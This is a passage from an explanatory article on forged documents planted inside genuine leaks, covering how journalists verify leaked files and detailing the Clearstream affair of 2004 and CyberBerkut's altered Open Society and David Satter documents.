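# Forged documents inside genuine leaks, and how far they can still be detected when AI can edit documents

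## How a leaked document is checked, and why a few forgeries are hard to find

A tainted leak is a set of genuine stolen files into which someone has deliberately placed false material. The term comes from *Tainted Leaks* (2017) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on journalists, activists and similar targets. Citizen Lab had found that CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, published documents from a journalist's email account after somebody had rewritten one of them. This kind of forgery takes much less invention than making a fake from nothing, because the stolen files supply the names, formats and routine surrounding detail. AI models reduce the work further, since they can change a line on a scanned page and fill in matching type and background.

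A leak is private or secret material that someone publishes, or passes to reporters, without the owner's consent. The leaker may be an employee who had every right to read the files. In a hack-and-leak operation, outsiders break into computers, steal files and publish them to harm the owner. It is often hard to tell whether files were leaked by an insider or stolen by hackers, partly because some people gain by obscuring the source. James Shires, in *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), points out that journalists or lawyers may hide an intrusion for legal reasons, while a victim may allege one to support an insurance claim. The Bavarian State Ministry of the Interior's *'Hack and Leak' & 'Hack and Publish'* defines hack-and-leak to allow for manipulated material as well as originals. All the files in one leak are together called its cache.

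### Why a forger mixes

The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned of tainted leaks in September 2016, before they had that name. *Organizational Doxing and Disinformation*, an essay on Schneier on Security, listed recent thefts from Sony, the US Democratic National Committee and others. The documents published from these thefts were all real, but Schneier predicted that hackers would sooner or later alter files before releasing them. He argued that forging thousands of documents is hard, but slipping one forgery into a real cache is much easier. He asked readers to imagine telling the press that everything in a leak is accurate except one email, or one line of a salary table. Schneier was surprised that nobody had seen this yet. According to Citizen Lab, it had already happened in November 2015, when CyberBerkut posted altered papers from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making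 organisation.

A forgery planted in a leak works because readers tend to trust leaks. Shires calls the word "leak" "a rare marker of authenticity", because readers assume the people who wrote the documents did not expect an audience. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, in the Munk School's *New Citizen Lab report reveals cyber espionage, disinformation campaign with Russian connections*, described the planted fakes as an attempt to look "credible by association with genuine, stolen documents". A reporter who has opened forty files and found them all genuine will tend to trust the next one.

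To prove that one file is false, the victim of a leak usually has to produce the true version. That means confirming the theft and publishing more of what the thieves took. Citizen Lab notes that owners may be unable or unwilling to do this, or the law may forbid it. A third party harmed by the forgery is in a worse position. An activist whose name was added to a foundation's budget does not have the real budget, and may not be able to tell which parts of the published one are true beyond what they know of their own affairs. Schneier concluded that people who call a document forged deserve at least a hearing, but someone embarrassed by a genuine document can make the same claim.

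### The checks

Verification often starts with the source. In The Intercept (2023), Micah Lee described checking hundreds of thousands of patient and prescription records that a hacker sent him in late 2021. They came from telehealth companies working with America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group. The hacker said that a program had sent thousands of requests to one company's website, each of which returned a different patient's record. Lee opened an account on the site and found that it requested exactly the fields in the records, with matching category names. This is good evidence for the hacker's account of how the data was obtained, but it doesn't show whether the hacker altered the data afterwards.

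The missing part is the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held a document and what they did to it. People disagree about how much this should matter to journalists. In 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast memos about George W. Bush's National Guard service that bore the name of a dead officer, Lieutenant Colonel Killian. TV Technology's *CBS News violated its own principles in Bush guard service story* reports that an independent panel later criticised the programme for, among other things, failing to look into its source's public and sometimes controversial background. James Goodale, a lawyer who defended the broadcast, argued that proof of custody matters in court but "is often irrelevant for journalists"; the panel's reply in The New York Review of Books called this astonishing. For a single document whose supposed author is dead, the panel was surely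 right. With hacked material, a full chain is seldom available and the hacker's motives are often unclear, as Philip Di Salvo (2026) notes in *Hacked, Leaked, Reported*, a study based on interviews with journalists who do this work. Reporters therefore look for evidence in the files themselves.

Metadata is data stored with a file about how it was made, such as its author, software and dates. Checking it catches careless forgers, for instance when a memo's creation date falls after the leak it supposedly came from. Schneier's warning applies here, since a creation date is easy to change and the change leaves no mark that a reader would notice. A publisher can also remove the metadata. CyberBerkut posted its rewritten document as screen captures, which carry none of the original file's metadata.

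People can also damage the evidence in a leak without meaning to deceive anyone. In 2021 The Washington Post obtained a portable drive said to hold data from the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the US president, and asked two security experts, Matt Green and Jake Williams, to examine it. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) explains that they found no clear evidence of tampering, but that years of handling had ruined some of the files that would have revealed any. Other people had also written new files to the drive, according to the newspaper's main article, which the blog emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022) quotes at length. Forensic analysts working for CBS News examined another copy and found no sign of tampering, and no new files from after April 2019, when the laptop arrived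 at the repair shop, according to the shop's records. Both findings can be right because they concern different copies, and a finding about one copy can't be assumed to hold for another.

Typography and layout are the oldest check. An examiner compares fonts, spacing, letterheads and signatures with papers known to come from the same office in the same years. A mismatch can be close to decisive evidence of forgery, but a match is much weaker evidence that a document is genuine. This is especially true in a leak, because whoever holds the cache has hundreds of documents to copy from, and AI editing makes copying them easier. People also tend to overstate an examiner's findings when they repeat them. The CBS programme told viewers that an expert had authenticated the Killian documents, but the panel found that he had authenticated one signature on one of them.

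Reporters also check whether a document agrees with other files and with public facts. *What are the NarcoFiles?* describes how the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative reporters, did this with more than seven million emails that hackers had taken from the Colombian prosecutor's office. Its reporters compared court case numbers with public records, identity numbers with public databases, company ownership with corporate registries, and the names of prosecutors and agents with the agencies' own web pages. The matches are strong evidence that the emails came from that office, but weaker evidence that any one email is genuine, because a forger could have looked up the same case number.

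A match with outside information is stronger evidence when a forger could hardly have known that information. Lee compared the email addresses of the 72,000 patients who had paid with about 38,000 addresses from an unrelated hack of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Several appeared in both. He then read those people's public posts and found that one patient had announced the medicine's arrival about a month after the consultation shown in the records. To invent that record, a forger would have had to find the person and the post, then write the record to fit. Still, Lee confirmed only a handful of the 255,000 patients, which is enough to show that the database is real but not that every record in it is genuine.

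The most powerful check on wording is a reference copy, a copy of the same document that reached the reporter by another route. Lee was able to use one in 2018, when a volunteer sent him a saved web page containing 11,000 private Twitter messages among WikiLeaks and its supporters. She gave him her password, and he logged in and saw the same conversation on Twitter's own servers, where only a Twitter insider could have planted a false message. He then downloaded a second copy with a separate tool so that he could compare it with the saved page. Reporters can rarely check a whole leak this way. More often they have reference copies for only part of it, and must judge how much the result shows about the rest.

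In 2019, Brazilian editors disagreed over whether checking some of the messages was enough to trust a leak called Vaza Jato, which contained Telegram messages between Sergio Moro, then a judge, and the prosecutors in a huge anti-corruption case. *In the Face of Disinformation* (2025) compares how two newspapers handled it. Reporters at Folha de S.Paulo, which had access to the archive, searched it for their colleagues' names and found real messages between those colleagues and prosecutors. They called this "a strong indication of the integrity of the material". An editor at Gazeta do Povo, which had no access, was not convinced. He said a hacker "may have put a point in the wrong place" and so changed the meaning, and that nobody could be certain otherwise.

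Folha's test was a good one because a forger working through the archive would not have known which conversations the newspaper could check, so widespread changes would probably have shown up. But Folha had no second copy of the messages that made news, which were between Moro and the prosecutors. The Gazeta editor's doubt would apply to almost every leak, though, and taken strictly it would rule out most reporting on leaks.

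Reporters also ask the people named in a document. The Post, for example, confirmed some emails with their other recipients. If a recipient has no stake in the matter and still has the message, reporters can compare it with the leaked version. Others are less useful because they forget or have reasons to lie, and some may not speak at all. Schneier describes newspapers holding tense conversations with governments about secret papers whose existence officials may not admit. Such conversations work only where the two sides already deal with each other regularly. Failure to deny a document is suggestive at best. Folha observed that the Vaza Jato prosecutors did not dispute the messages at first, but began to speak of possible alterations four days later.

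A digital signature is a code computed with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the signed content has changed. Many mail servers sign the messages they send, under a standard called DKIM. Green and Williams between them verified about 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 emails on the Biden drive this way, or 17%. No other check gives as firm an answer about a single file. It can't settle whether the other 83% are genuine, since a real message may lack a usable signature. The experts also cautioned that intruders who had broken into a company's mail server could have signed false messages with its key. A valid signature shows that the server sent the words, not that they are true.

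### The arithmetic of a sample

When a newsroom says it has authenticated a leak, it has nearly always shown that the cache came from where the source said and looked closely at a small share of the files. The archives that reporters rely on work the same way. *Working With Hackers*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes two, OCCRP's Aleph and the collective Distributed Denial of Secrets, which post hacked data only after verifying it. This is a sound defence against an entirely made-up cache, but it does very little against three forged files in a real one, because a close look at a small share of the files will probably miss them.

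Suppose a leak contains 20,000 files, three of them forged, and a newsroom picks 500 at random and checks each one perfectly. Each forgery has a 97.5% chance of being missing from the sample, so the chance that all three are missing is 0.975³, or about 0.927. That leaves the newsroom roughly a 7% chance of finding at least one. To raise this to 95%, it would have to check a fraction *f* of the files where (1 − *f*)³ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 0.63, or about 12,600 files. If there were only one forgery, it would have to check 19,000 files for the same 95% chance.

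Assuming that the examiner recognises every forgery is also generous. If the examiner recognises a forgery only half the time, checking a sample of 500 files has less than a 4% chance of exposing one, and checking all 20,000 still has a one in eight chance of missing all three.

A clean sample of 500 files still makes large-scale fabrication unlikely, because if the cache held 120 or more forgeries, at least one would turn up about 95% of the time. But such a sample is only weak evidence against a handful of forgeries. An editor who initially sees a 50% chance that someone planted three fakes should still put the chance at 48% after 500 clean files.

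Reporters search leaks for famous names and large sums, so a forger who wants an effect plants files that such searches will find. The planted file is therefore likely to surface early and to be among the first that anyone wants to quote. The remedy is to check each file that a story depends on, however trustworthy the leak as a whole seems. Ten articles that each rest on five documents need fifty thorough checks, far fewer than 12,600. The Post did roughly this for the emails it wrote about, asking whether the experts could verify the signature and whether outside evidence supported the message, such as Swedish government records about an office that Hunter Biden rented or bank documents that Senate investigators had obtained.

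Some stories have to be dropped because the documents behind them cannot be verified. One of the most widely reported emails from the drive, which people took to refer to Joe Biden as "the big guy", had no verifiable signature, and the experts could not authenticate it. Distributed Denial of Secrets withheld the membership lists of the Oath Keepers, an American militia, because it could not independently verify thousands of names. OCCRP's reporters treated the Colombian emails as leads and looked for evidence elsewhere, so leaked documents were only a small part of the sources in most of their articles. This work takes time, and Citizen Lab worries that people may already believe the false version by the time careful reporters finish. For the remaining cases, Lee advises newsrooms to explain in print why they trust the data, and to say plainly when they publish something they could not authenticate.

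### Four kinds of falsification

An edited file is a real document with changes, such as an added name, an altered figure or a deleted sentence. Most of its details are still true, so they will pass a check against public facts. Comparing the file with a reference copy reveals the changes at once, and if the original was digitally signed, the signature will no longer verify.

An invented file placed in the cache has no true version to compare it with. The owner can search the archive and report finding nothing, but outsiders must take the owner's word for it unless the other party to the supposed correspondence opens their own mailbox. Unlike an edited email, an invented one is isolated, which can give it away. Real messages draw replies and get quoted later in the thread, and a forger who wants those has to invent them too.

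Some fakes circulate alongside a leak without ever being part of it, and people believe them because of rumour. Citizen Lab reports that a few days before thieves released documents from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign in 2017, forged papers appeared alleging that he had foreign bank accounts. Snopes' *Latest in the Hunter Biden Laptop Saga* (2022) mentions a false claim that the laptop contained a compromising photograph. This kind of fake is the easiest to expose if someone trustworthy has the whole cache and checks it. Most readers don't have the cache or the patience to search it, and they readily believe false claims about what a famous leak contained.

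When files are deleted or selectively released, the remaining files are all genuine and pass every check. A missing reply can reverse the meaning of the message before it, and only a fuller copy, not a signature on the surviving message, will reveal the gap. Selection can be innocent. Before Lee's WikiLeaks source gave him the password to her account, she had deleted all her private messages except the one conversation that mattered, presumably for her own privacy, and that conversation was complete from its first message. The publisher can also do the selecting. Gazeta do Povo complained that everything the public had seen of the Vaza Jato messages in June 2019 came from The Intercept Brasil's own editing of an archive that outsiders could not inspect.

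## Clearstream, 2004: names added to genuine bank records

In 2004 an anonymous informer sent a French judge lists of account holders at Clearstream, a Luxembourg clearing house that settles payments and securities trades between banks. The lists came from genuine company records, but somebody had added the names of French politicians and executives, including Nicolas Sarkozy, then finance minister and later president. With dozens of false rows among the true ones, this was a tainted leak, a term Citizen Lab introduced thirteen years later.

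### From the auditor's copy to the judge

The records left Clearstream because of *Révélation$*, a book that the journalist Denis Robert and Ernest Backes, a former Clearstream executive, published in February 2001. It accused the company of hiding crime on a large scale. Komisar (2002), in *Clearstream*, described the central charge as "a secret bookkeeping system" that let clients hide their money. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen then examined Clearstream for signs of money laundering.

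Siemes (2010), a political scientist at Trier University, writes in *Hahnenkampf und Politkrimi* that Florian Bourges, a 23-year-old working on the audit between June and November 2001, copied the account lists and gave them to Robert some months later. Robert wanted help reading them and turned to Imad Lahoud, a former investment banker who had done business through Clearstream and had recently come out of custody in a fraud case. World Socialist Web Site's *The Clearstream trial* (2009), a partisan but detailed account, puts their meeting in December 2002 and adds that Robert apparently did not know that Lahoud was also working with the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service. The lists that Robert handed over reportedly named no French politicians.

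Lahoud passed the lists to Jean-Louis Gergorin, a vice-president of the aerospace group EADS, the parent company of Airbus. According to Siemes, Lahoud claimed to have got them by breaking into Clearstream's computers. This lie protected the forgery, because anyone who knew the real source could have asked Robert for his copy and compared the two. Gergorin was also receptive, because he suspected the Russian mafia of plotting against EADS and was convinced that somebody had poisoned one of its founders, Jean-Luc Lagardère, who died in March 2003.

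*French political scandal threatens Jaques Chirac's legacy* (Ganley, 2006) reports that the French Defence Ministry began checking the list in November 2003. On 9 January 2004 the foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, met his old friend and former boss Gergorin and General Philippe Rondot, a veteran intelligence officer. Villepin asked Rondot to investigate. Rondot later testified that they had discussed Sarkozy, Villepin's main rival on the right, as one of the people on the list. Villepin said that Sarkozy's name had come up only because Sarkozy was interior minister at the time.

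The judge was Renaud van Ruymbeke, who was investigating suspected kickbacks from the 1991 sale of French frigates to Taiwan. According to a chronology by the news agency AFP, Expatica's *‘French Watergate’* (2006), he received two letters and a CD-ROM on 3 May and 14 June 2004. Gergorin admitted in June 2006 that he had sent them.

### Why the lists were believable

Van Ruymbeke had been investigating the frigate case since 2001, and the letters offered him names matched to account numbers, which such an inquiry needs most. The allegations were also of a familiar kind by then, because earlier scandals, above all the one around the oil company Elf Aquitaine, had shown French companies paying fees and fictitious salaries to politicians of every party.

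Robert's book helped the forgery less directly. In it, Robert had told the public that Clearstream account lists existed, had already leaked once, and held secrets. The book was not evidence that these particular lists were genuine, because Bourges made his copy after it came out. According to a 2011 French ruling in one of Clearstream's libel cases against Robert, hosted by Dalloz Étudiant, the company understood the accusation to be that it let clients open accounts that do not "officially" exist. Anyone who accepted that would expect a secret account to be missing from the official books, which made any added name hard to disprove.

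There were also reasons for caution. In March 2004, weeks before the first letter, a Paris court ordered Robert, his publisher and the broadcaster Canal+ to pay Clearstream damages over the laundering claims. Finextra's *Clearstream wins money laundering libel case* reports that the court rejected the evidence of Backes and another former employee. Robert continued to contest the case, and France's highest court ruled in his favour in 2011. That ruling concerned what a serious journalist may publish and did not find that Clearstream had laundered money.

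The forger listed Nicolas Sarkozy as "Paul Nagy" and "Stéphane Bocsa", names taken from his full name, Nicolas Paul Stéphane Sarkozy de Nagy-Bocsa. A reader who worked this out might trust the list more because he had made the discovery himself. The aliases also made the simplest test useless, since a search of a bank's records for "Sarkozy" would find nothing whether the list was true or false. Anyone checking the list had to ask about the aliases and account numbers.

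### How the forgery came apart

The false entries on the CD-ROM could be exposed without studying it for traces of editing. Each row lists an account and its holder, and somebody else can check whether that account exists and belongs to that person. An account list is a plain table, with no letterhead, signature or typeface to compare, so a well-made false row looks exactly like a true one.

Rondot was doubtful early on. His notes describe the case against Sarkozy as a handsome intellectual construction and suggest a political manipulation. In July 2004 Villepin, by then interior minister, ordered a second inquiry from the DST, the domestic intelligence service, without telling it about the first. According to Siemes, all the inquiries concluded that the documents were forgeries and that somebody had inserted names afterwards. Siemes considers it decisive that Sarkozy had never held accounts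 under the names Nagy or Bocsa at the Italian bank in question. Clearstream mostly serves banks, so a private person's account there would normally run through another bank. This gave investigators a second set of records to ask about, in another country.

The Irish Times' *Villepin questioned by judges in Sarkozy smear claim inquiry* says that van Ruymbeke "quickly established" that the accusations were false and the accounts did not exist, but the AFP chronology dates his finding to December 2005, nineteen months after the first letter. The check was slow partly because a French judge has no power over banks in Luxembourg or Italy and has to ask the authorities there. French secrecy also got in the way. In a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy asked about computer listings that investigators had seized at EADS headquarters. The judge in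 charge had asked the state to declassify them on 5 August 2005, and the deputy wanted to know why the commission that advises on such requests had never received this one.

In November 2004 Sarkozy accused Villepin of withholding an intelligence report which showed that the claims were fabricated. If he was right, the people named on the list remained under suspicion for at least another year while a ministry had the evidence to clear them. Several of the industrialists on the list had already taken legal action, and on 3 September 2004 two other judges, Jean-Marie d'Huy and Henri Pons, opened a defamation inquiry. That inquiry, rather than the one into the frigates, led to the searches of 2006 and to the trial.

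Witnesses said that intelligence contacts who already distrusted Gergorin had given him certain names misspelled on purpose, so that they could recognise their information if he used it. Those misspellings turned up in the documents, which was further evidence of forgery. Clearstream's records might have contained accidental errors, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the bank had made the same mistakes that the contacts had invented. The misspellings also pointed to the route by which the false names had arrived, which the banks' answers could not do. This method works only if someone plants the errors before the forgery is made.

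Checking the source would also have helped, up to a point. The World Socialist Web Site reports that in June 2004 Rondot offered the CIA information from Lahoud about Osama bin Laden's finances, and that the CIA said it did not trust Lahoud and persuaded Rondot to drop him. Van Ruymbeke knew that Gergorin had written the anonymous letters. Official inspectors later criticised Van Ruymbeke for questioning Gergorin off the record and for not naming him to d'Huy and Pons, according to *Renaud Van Ruymbeke* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But Gergorin was a senior executive with good connections, and learning his name might well have made the lists look more credible. To reach the doubtful source, they would have had to trace the lists one step further back, to Lahoud.

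### The trials

Five men stood trial in Paris from 21 September to 23 October 2009, and the court gave its verdicts on 28 January 2010.

| Defendant | Part in the affair | Verdict, January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominique de Villepin | Ordered inquiries into the lists | Acquitted on all four counts |
| Jean-Louis Gergorin | Sent the lists to the judge | Guilty: three years in prison, 21 months of them suspended, and a €40,000 fine |
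| Imad Lahoud | Confessed to adding Sarkozy's name | Guilty: three years in prison, 18 months of them suspended, and a €40,000 fine |
| Florian Bourges | Copied the original lists | Guilty: four months, suspended |
| Denis Robert | Gave the lists to Lahoud | Acquitted |

The court convicted Gergorin and Lahoud of slander and of using false documents. HeraldNet's *Court acquits former French PM in smear trial* gives Bourges's offence as abuse of confidence, while a BBC summary preserved by News Sniffer adds theft. Villepin was charged with complicity in slander, complicity in the use of forgeries, dealing in stolen property and breach of trust. According to Capital FM's *Villepin acquitted in smear trial*, the presiding judge, Dominique Pauthe, ruled that it "was not proven" that Villepin knew the lists were fake, which is a narrower finding than that he did not know.

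Sarkozy, by then president, did not appeal, but the prosecutors did the next day. They argued that Villepin should have told the judicial authorities about the list sooner, according to JURIST's *France appeals court upholds acquittal of ex-PM* (2011). The Paris appeals court cleared him again in September 2011. According to AFP's report in Naharnet, *French Court Acquits Sarkozy Rival over Smear Scandal*, Gergorin got six months in jail, down from the fifteen he had originally been due to serve, and Lahoud got eighteen. Each was fined €40,000. Arab News' *Appeals court clears Villepin of smear campaign charges* says more loosely that the court upheld their sentences.

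The trials did not settle why anyone falsified the listings. Lahoud and Gergorin each blamed the other. According to elEconomista's *Former French PM cleared of smear in blow to Sarkozy*, the judges noted that many of the executives on the lists were Gergorin's rivals in the aerospace and defence industry. That would explain those names but not Sarkozy's, and The Independent's *Villepin cleared of smearing Sarkozy* called his sudden appearance on the lists unexplained. Bank records could show that a row was false, but finding out who had typed it took police searches, a confession and more than six years, and the answer was still incomplete.

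### When the bank has a reason to lie

Asking the issuer, the institution that supposedly made the record, is in principle a decisive check. It works however skilful the forgery is, because it tests what the document describes rather than the document itself. In the Clearstream affair, though, the issuer was itself accused of keeping secret accounts. Clearstream would very probably have denied that the Nagy and Bocsa accounts existed even if they were real, so its denial would have been weak evidence that they were fake.

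Such a denial should barely change an investigator's estimate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he starts out 50% sure the accounts are real, and thinks a bank with secret accounts would deny them 95% of the time, while a bank without them would always deny them. After the denial, he should still put the chance at about 49%. Now suppose he also gets an answer from the Italian bank, which he thinks would hide a real account only one time in ten. If it also reports finding nothing, his estimate drops to about 9%. The second answer changes his estimate much more because the Italian bank had much less reason to lie.

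This assumes that the two banks would not lie together, which a determined sceptic could dispute, since Robert's theory was about a system that banks used to help one another's clients. Nor would every sceptic accept Luxembourg's word for its own clearing house. A section heading in a French Assemblée nationale report on the country describes its laws as designed to attract foreign capital. But the lie becomes less likely as more institutions have to join in, across several countries and with French intelligence services of divided loyalties looking on. A false answer would also have been risky for Clearstream, which was winning in court in 2004. The discovery of a single hidden account belonging to a minister would have given its critics the proof they lacked.

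Investigators could also have used the leak to check the records without relying on what Clearstream chose to say in 2004. Bourges had made his copy in 2001, before anybody had a motive to add Sarkozy, and had given it to Robert. Comparing it with the judge's CD-ROM would have shown which rows were new. The comparison couldn't have distinguished an invented account from a real one opened after 2001, and an auditor sees only the books that the company shows him. Still, it would have narrowed the problem to a short list of names, each of which needed an explanation.

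All this was possible because the false rows gave account numbers, which let investigators ask a precise question, and because the accounts would have left traces at more than one institution. A forged change to a private memo or a budget gives investigators neither advantage.

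## CyberBerkut, 2015–2016: edited papers among genuine stolen ones

Citizen Lab exposed the changes in the altered papers that CyberBerkut published in 2015 and 2016 by getting a second copy of each document and comparing the two. The papers contained no account numbers that investigators could check with a bank.

CyberBerkut had published stolen material before. According to Morgus's *Whodunnit?* (2016), it released staff correspondence from Ukraine's election commission and information about the commission's servers in late May 2014. In the following days, which included a presidential election, it claimed to have broken in again and attacked the website that told voters how and where to vote.

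### A journalist's report, rewritten

David Satter is an American journalist whose book *Darkness at Dawn* investigated whether Russia's security service was behind the 1999 apartment bombings that the government used to justify the second Chechen war. Russia banned him in 2013. On 5 October 2016 he received an email disguised as a Google warning that somebody had his password, and a similar one two days later. He clicked the link in the second email and typed his password into a fake Google sign-in page. He had temporarily switched off the second passcode that might have kept the thieves out. Shortly after he entered his password, Google recorded a login from a Romanian address.

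On 22 October, fifteen days later, CyberBerkut posted several of Satter's documents. Citizen Lab saw signs of editing in only one, a report he had written for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-making body. The report described an investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, which the US government founded in 1951 to broadcast to the Soviet Union. Radio Liberty's American funding was public knowledge, so the genuine report probably would not have embarrassed anyone.

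The editor turned the document into evidence of a scheme to pay journalists and activists for anti-government stories across the Russian press. This took many small changes, because each one required others. A project at one broadcaster could not have produced articles in other publications, so the editor removed or reworded mentions of Radio Liberty throughout and cut a note about a translator who worked there. The editor also cut a remark near the end about the risks of writing "without the protection of a full time job". Citizen Lab suggests that this may have been only because the sentence named Radio Liberty, or that the editor may have wanted the work to look more clandestine.

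The original report listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, on history, economics and politics. The altered version lists 24. The ten additions deal with corruption and wealth among people close to Vladimir Putin, with subjects such as the cellist Sergei Roldugin and the fund that Putin's daughter manages. Four carry the name of Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician whose Foundation for Fighting Corruption published investigations of this sort. The editor also changed the report's dates and totals to fit the longer list.

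Almost all the added articles exist, so a reporter who searched for their titles would have found them in real publications and might well have trusted the document more. The document falsely claimed that Satter's project had paid for them, and searching for the articles could not test that claim. CyberBerkut's screen captures also provided no metadata to examine.

Readers could have tested one addition by waiting. The altered report announced an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova, on a matter involving "senior Russian officials and businessmen", which the newspaper Vedomosti was to publish on 24 or 25 October, two or three days after CyberBerkut's post. Citizen Lab says in its opening summary that the timing strongly suggests advance knowledge of an unpublished investigation, and that the operators may have been spying on journalists. The body of its report is rightly more cautious.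 Citizen Lab found no published article that matched the description, and it allows that the forger may have invented the article or guessed wrongly. It identified at least one other target whose account might have held the information, but could not confirm that the thieves had got into it.

Just Security asked John Scott-Railton, who co-wrote the report, about this in *Q & A With Citizen Lab on “Tainted Leaks” and Russia’s Disinformation* (2017). He said the operators clearly knew Russian journalism and knew of Vinogradova, but he could not say whether the article was real. An article that never appeared is poor evidence of foreknowledge and slightly better evidence that somebody had tampered with the list, though newspapers do drop stories.

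### Two releases of the same files

On 21 November 2015, eleven months before it posted Satter's report, CyberBerkut published papers stolen that year from the Open Society Foundations. Citizen Lab describes changes in three of the documents. Like those in Satter's report, the changes tied Navalny to foreign money.

| Document | What the editor added | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A row showing a grant to Navalny's foundation | A dollar sum in the "Approved Date" column |
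| Proposed funding strategy | Navalny's foundation in a list of groups to support; later, the media outlets Echo Moscow, RosBusinessConsulting and Vedomosti | A leftover "an" before "news sites", which had been singular |
| Paper on Russia's law on non-governmental organisations | Navalny's foundation, apparently receiving money through the Russian online service Yandex | None reported |

On 13 August 2016 the website DC Leaks published a much larger set of the foundations' files, as Common Dreams (2016) reported two days later. *Soros, the Open Society Foundations, and the Continued Political Hacks* (Dissent, 2016) cites a count of 2,576 files. Some were unaltered versions of papers that CyberBerkut had already published with changes.

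The reporter Elias Groll described the differences in Foreign Policy's *Turns out You Can’t Trust Russian Hackers Anymore* (2016), ten days after the release. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *October surprise from Putin?* (2016), he found at least three documents in both forms, and CyberBerkut's versions contained Navalny's name, false dollar amounts and invented wording. Citizen Lab later confirmed each of Groll's observations and found more changes.

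The comparison took little work, because it only required looking up the few papers that CyberBerkut had posted. But the method depends on luck, since without the second release outsiders would have had nothing to compare them with.

Comparing two versions also shows only that they differ, not which is genuine or whether both are. An organisation may keep several drafts of a strategy paper, and the list of groups it plans to support may change between drafts. DC Leaks was not a trustworthy publisher either, since US intelligence agencies have accused it of being a front for Russian spies. Citizen Lab therefore asked the foundations' IT staff for the originals and used them to authenticate the copies on DC Leaks.

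The foundations had an interest in the answer, much as Clearstream did, because admitting to any payments to Navalny would have hurt him. Citizen Lab had one too, since the Open Society Foundations help fund it, as it discloses in a footnote. But the copies on DC Leaks make the finding hard to dispute. If the foundations had removed the lines about Navalny from their own files after the theft, the stolen copies would still have contained them. Whoever ran DC Leaks was trying to embarrass George Soros, the foundations' founder, and had no obvious reason to delete evidence against him.

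Two slips in the table, a sum of money under the wrong heading and a stray "an", also suggest that CyberBerkut's versions were the edited ones. Citizen Lab thinks the editors may have been in a hurry, which could easily explain the misplaced sum. An attentive reader could have noticed both slips in November 2015 without a second copy to compare. But genuine office papers contain plenty of such mistakes, so neither slip would have proved much on its own, and an AI model asked to rework the sentence would probably not have left the stray "an" in it.

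The evidence about Satter's report is somewhat weaker, because the reference copy came from Satter himself, whom the altered version accused. The National Endowment for Democracy should also have had the report as he sent it, which would be a copy outside his control. His version is still convincing, partly because the edits follow the same pattern as those in the foundations' papers. Navalny's name appears in the published versions from both thefts but not in the owners' copies, and nothing in the thefts explains this except editing.

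### What the press missed

The altered foundation papers had been public for nine months before Groll's article described them in Foreign Policy, and even then few people seem to have noticed. The next month, Schneier warned of altered leaks as a danger still to come. American officials had already thought about the danger in general terms. According to CyberScoop's *How phishing emails sent by Russian hackers produce propaganda*, James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, warned in late 2015 of adversaries who would manipulate data as well as steal it. CyberBerkut posted the foundations' papers at about that time.

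Satter's report drew more attention, mostly from people who accepted it. CyberBerkut presented the file as evidence that the United States was backing a "colour revolution" in Russia. The term refers to the popular protest movements in former Soviet countries in the early 2000s. RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, and Sputnik Radio covered the story and quoted people who called the leak proof of a CIA plot. SM News and the site Vesti.lv repeated the story. Other Russian-language outlets reported that Satter had ordered the investigations by Navalny's foundation.

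RIA Novosti's report cited "over 20" articles meant to discredit Putin and his circle. That figure could only have come from the altered version, since the original listed 14, many of which were not about Putin's circle. Anyone who has the original can use a detail like this to identify later stories that relied on the forgery, but not to tell whether the journalists knew the file was false.

Checks available in October 2016 would have helped only a little. A reporter could have asked the journalists who wrote the added articles whether Satter had paid them, but a secretly paid journalist would also have said no. Satter could have produced his own copy, as he later did for Citizen Lab, but Citizen Lab did not publish its comparison until 25 May 2017, seven months after the post.

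Corrections can introduce new errors. CyberScoop described the Satter document as an email that "proved to be fake", although Citizen Lab had found that it was a genuine report with extensive edits. A reader who hears that the whole document was invented, and then learns that Satter did write a report about a Radio Liberty project, may conclude that the correction was false and the leak was true.

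### Who did the editing

Citizen Lab learned a lot about the people who stole the documents but almost nothing about whoever edited them. The link in Satter's email came from a link-shortening service that assigns its codes in sequence. The researchers looked up thousands of neighbouring codes and found other links that the same people had made at about the same time. Each led to a fake login page whose address contained the intended victim's email address in encoded form. From these links and others from a related campaign that June, the researchers identified 218 targets connected to 39 countries. The targets included a former Russian prime minister, ambassadors and journalists.

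Several details connected this campaign with Fancy Bear, a hacking group also called APT28, which security companies and the US government tie to the Russian state. The phishing emails sent to Satter and to a contributor to the investigative website Bellingcat came from the same address and had the same misspelled footer. Their links were encoded in the same way as those in the emails that targeted Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in March 2016. An account that the thieves seem to have used for testing had also registered a web domain that earlier research associated with Fancy Bear. Citizen Lab called this strong but inconclusive circumstantial evidence that the Russian government sponsored the operation.

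Citizen Lab could not establish how the report got from Satter's mailbox to CyberBerkut in the fifteen days between the theft and the post, who changed it, or whether the thieves, the editor and the publisher were the same people. It also notes that Russian agencies use criminal groups as proxies, and that several groups may attack the same target without knowing about each other.

They could not explain the unaltered release on DC Leaks either. The Philadelphia Inquirer assumed that the hackers had "goofed" by posting both versions. Scott-Railton found it easy to imagine poor coordination or inattention, since matching the two releases would have taken careful work, but said that nobody may ever know. Separate teams are a reasonable guess, because a single team that had forged the papers would have been careless to publish the unaltered versions too.

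In October 2018 the British government went further than Citizen Lab had. Its *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* lists both APT 28 and "Cyber Berkut" among the names associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. This official assessment fits the technical evidence, but it doesn't identify the person or unit that rewrote Satter's report.

### A "confidential" stamp

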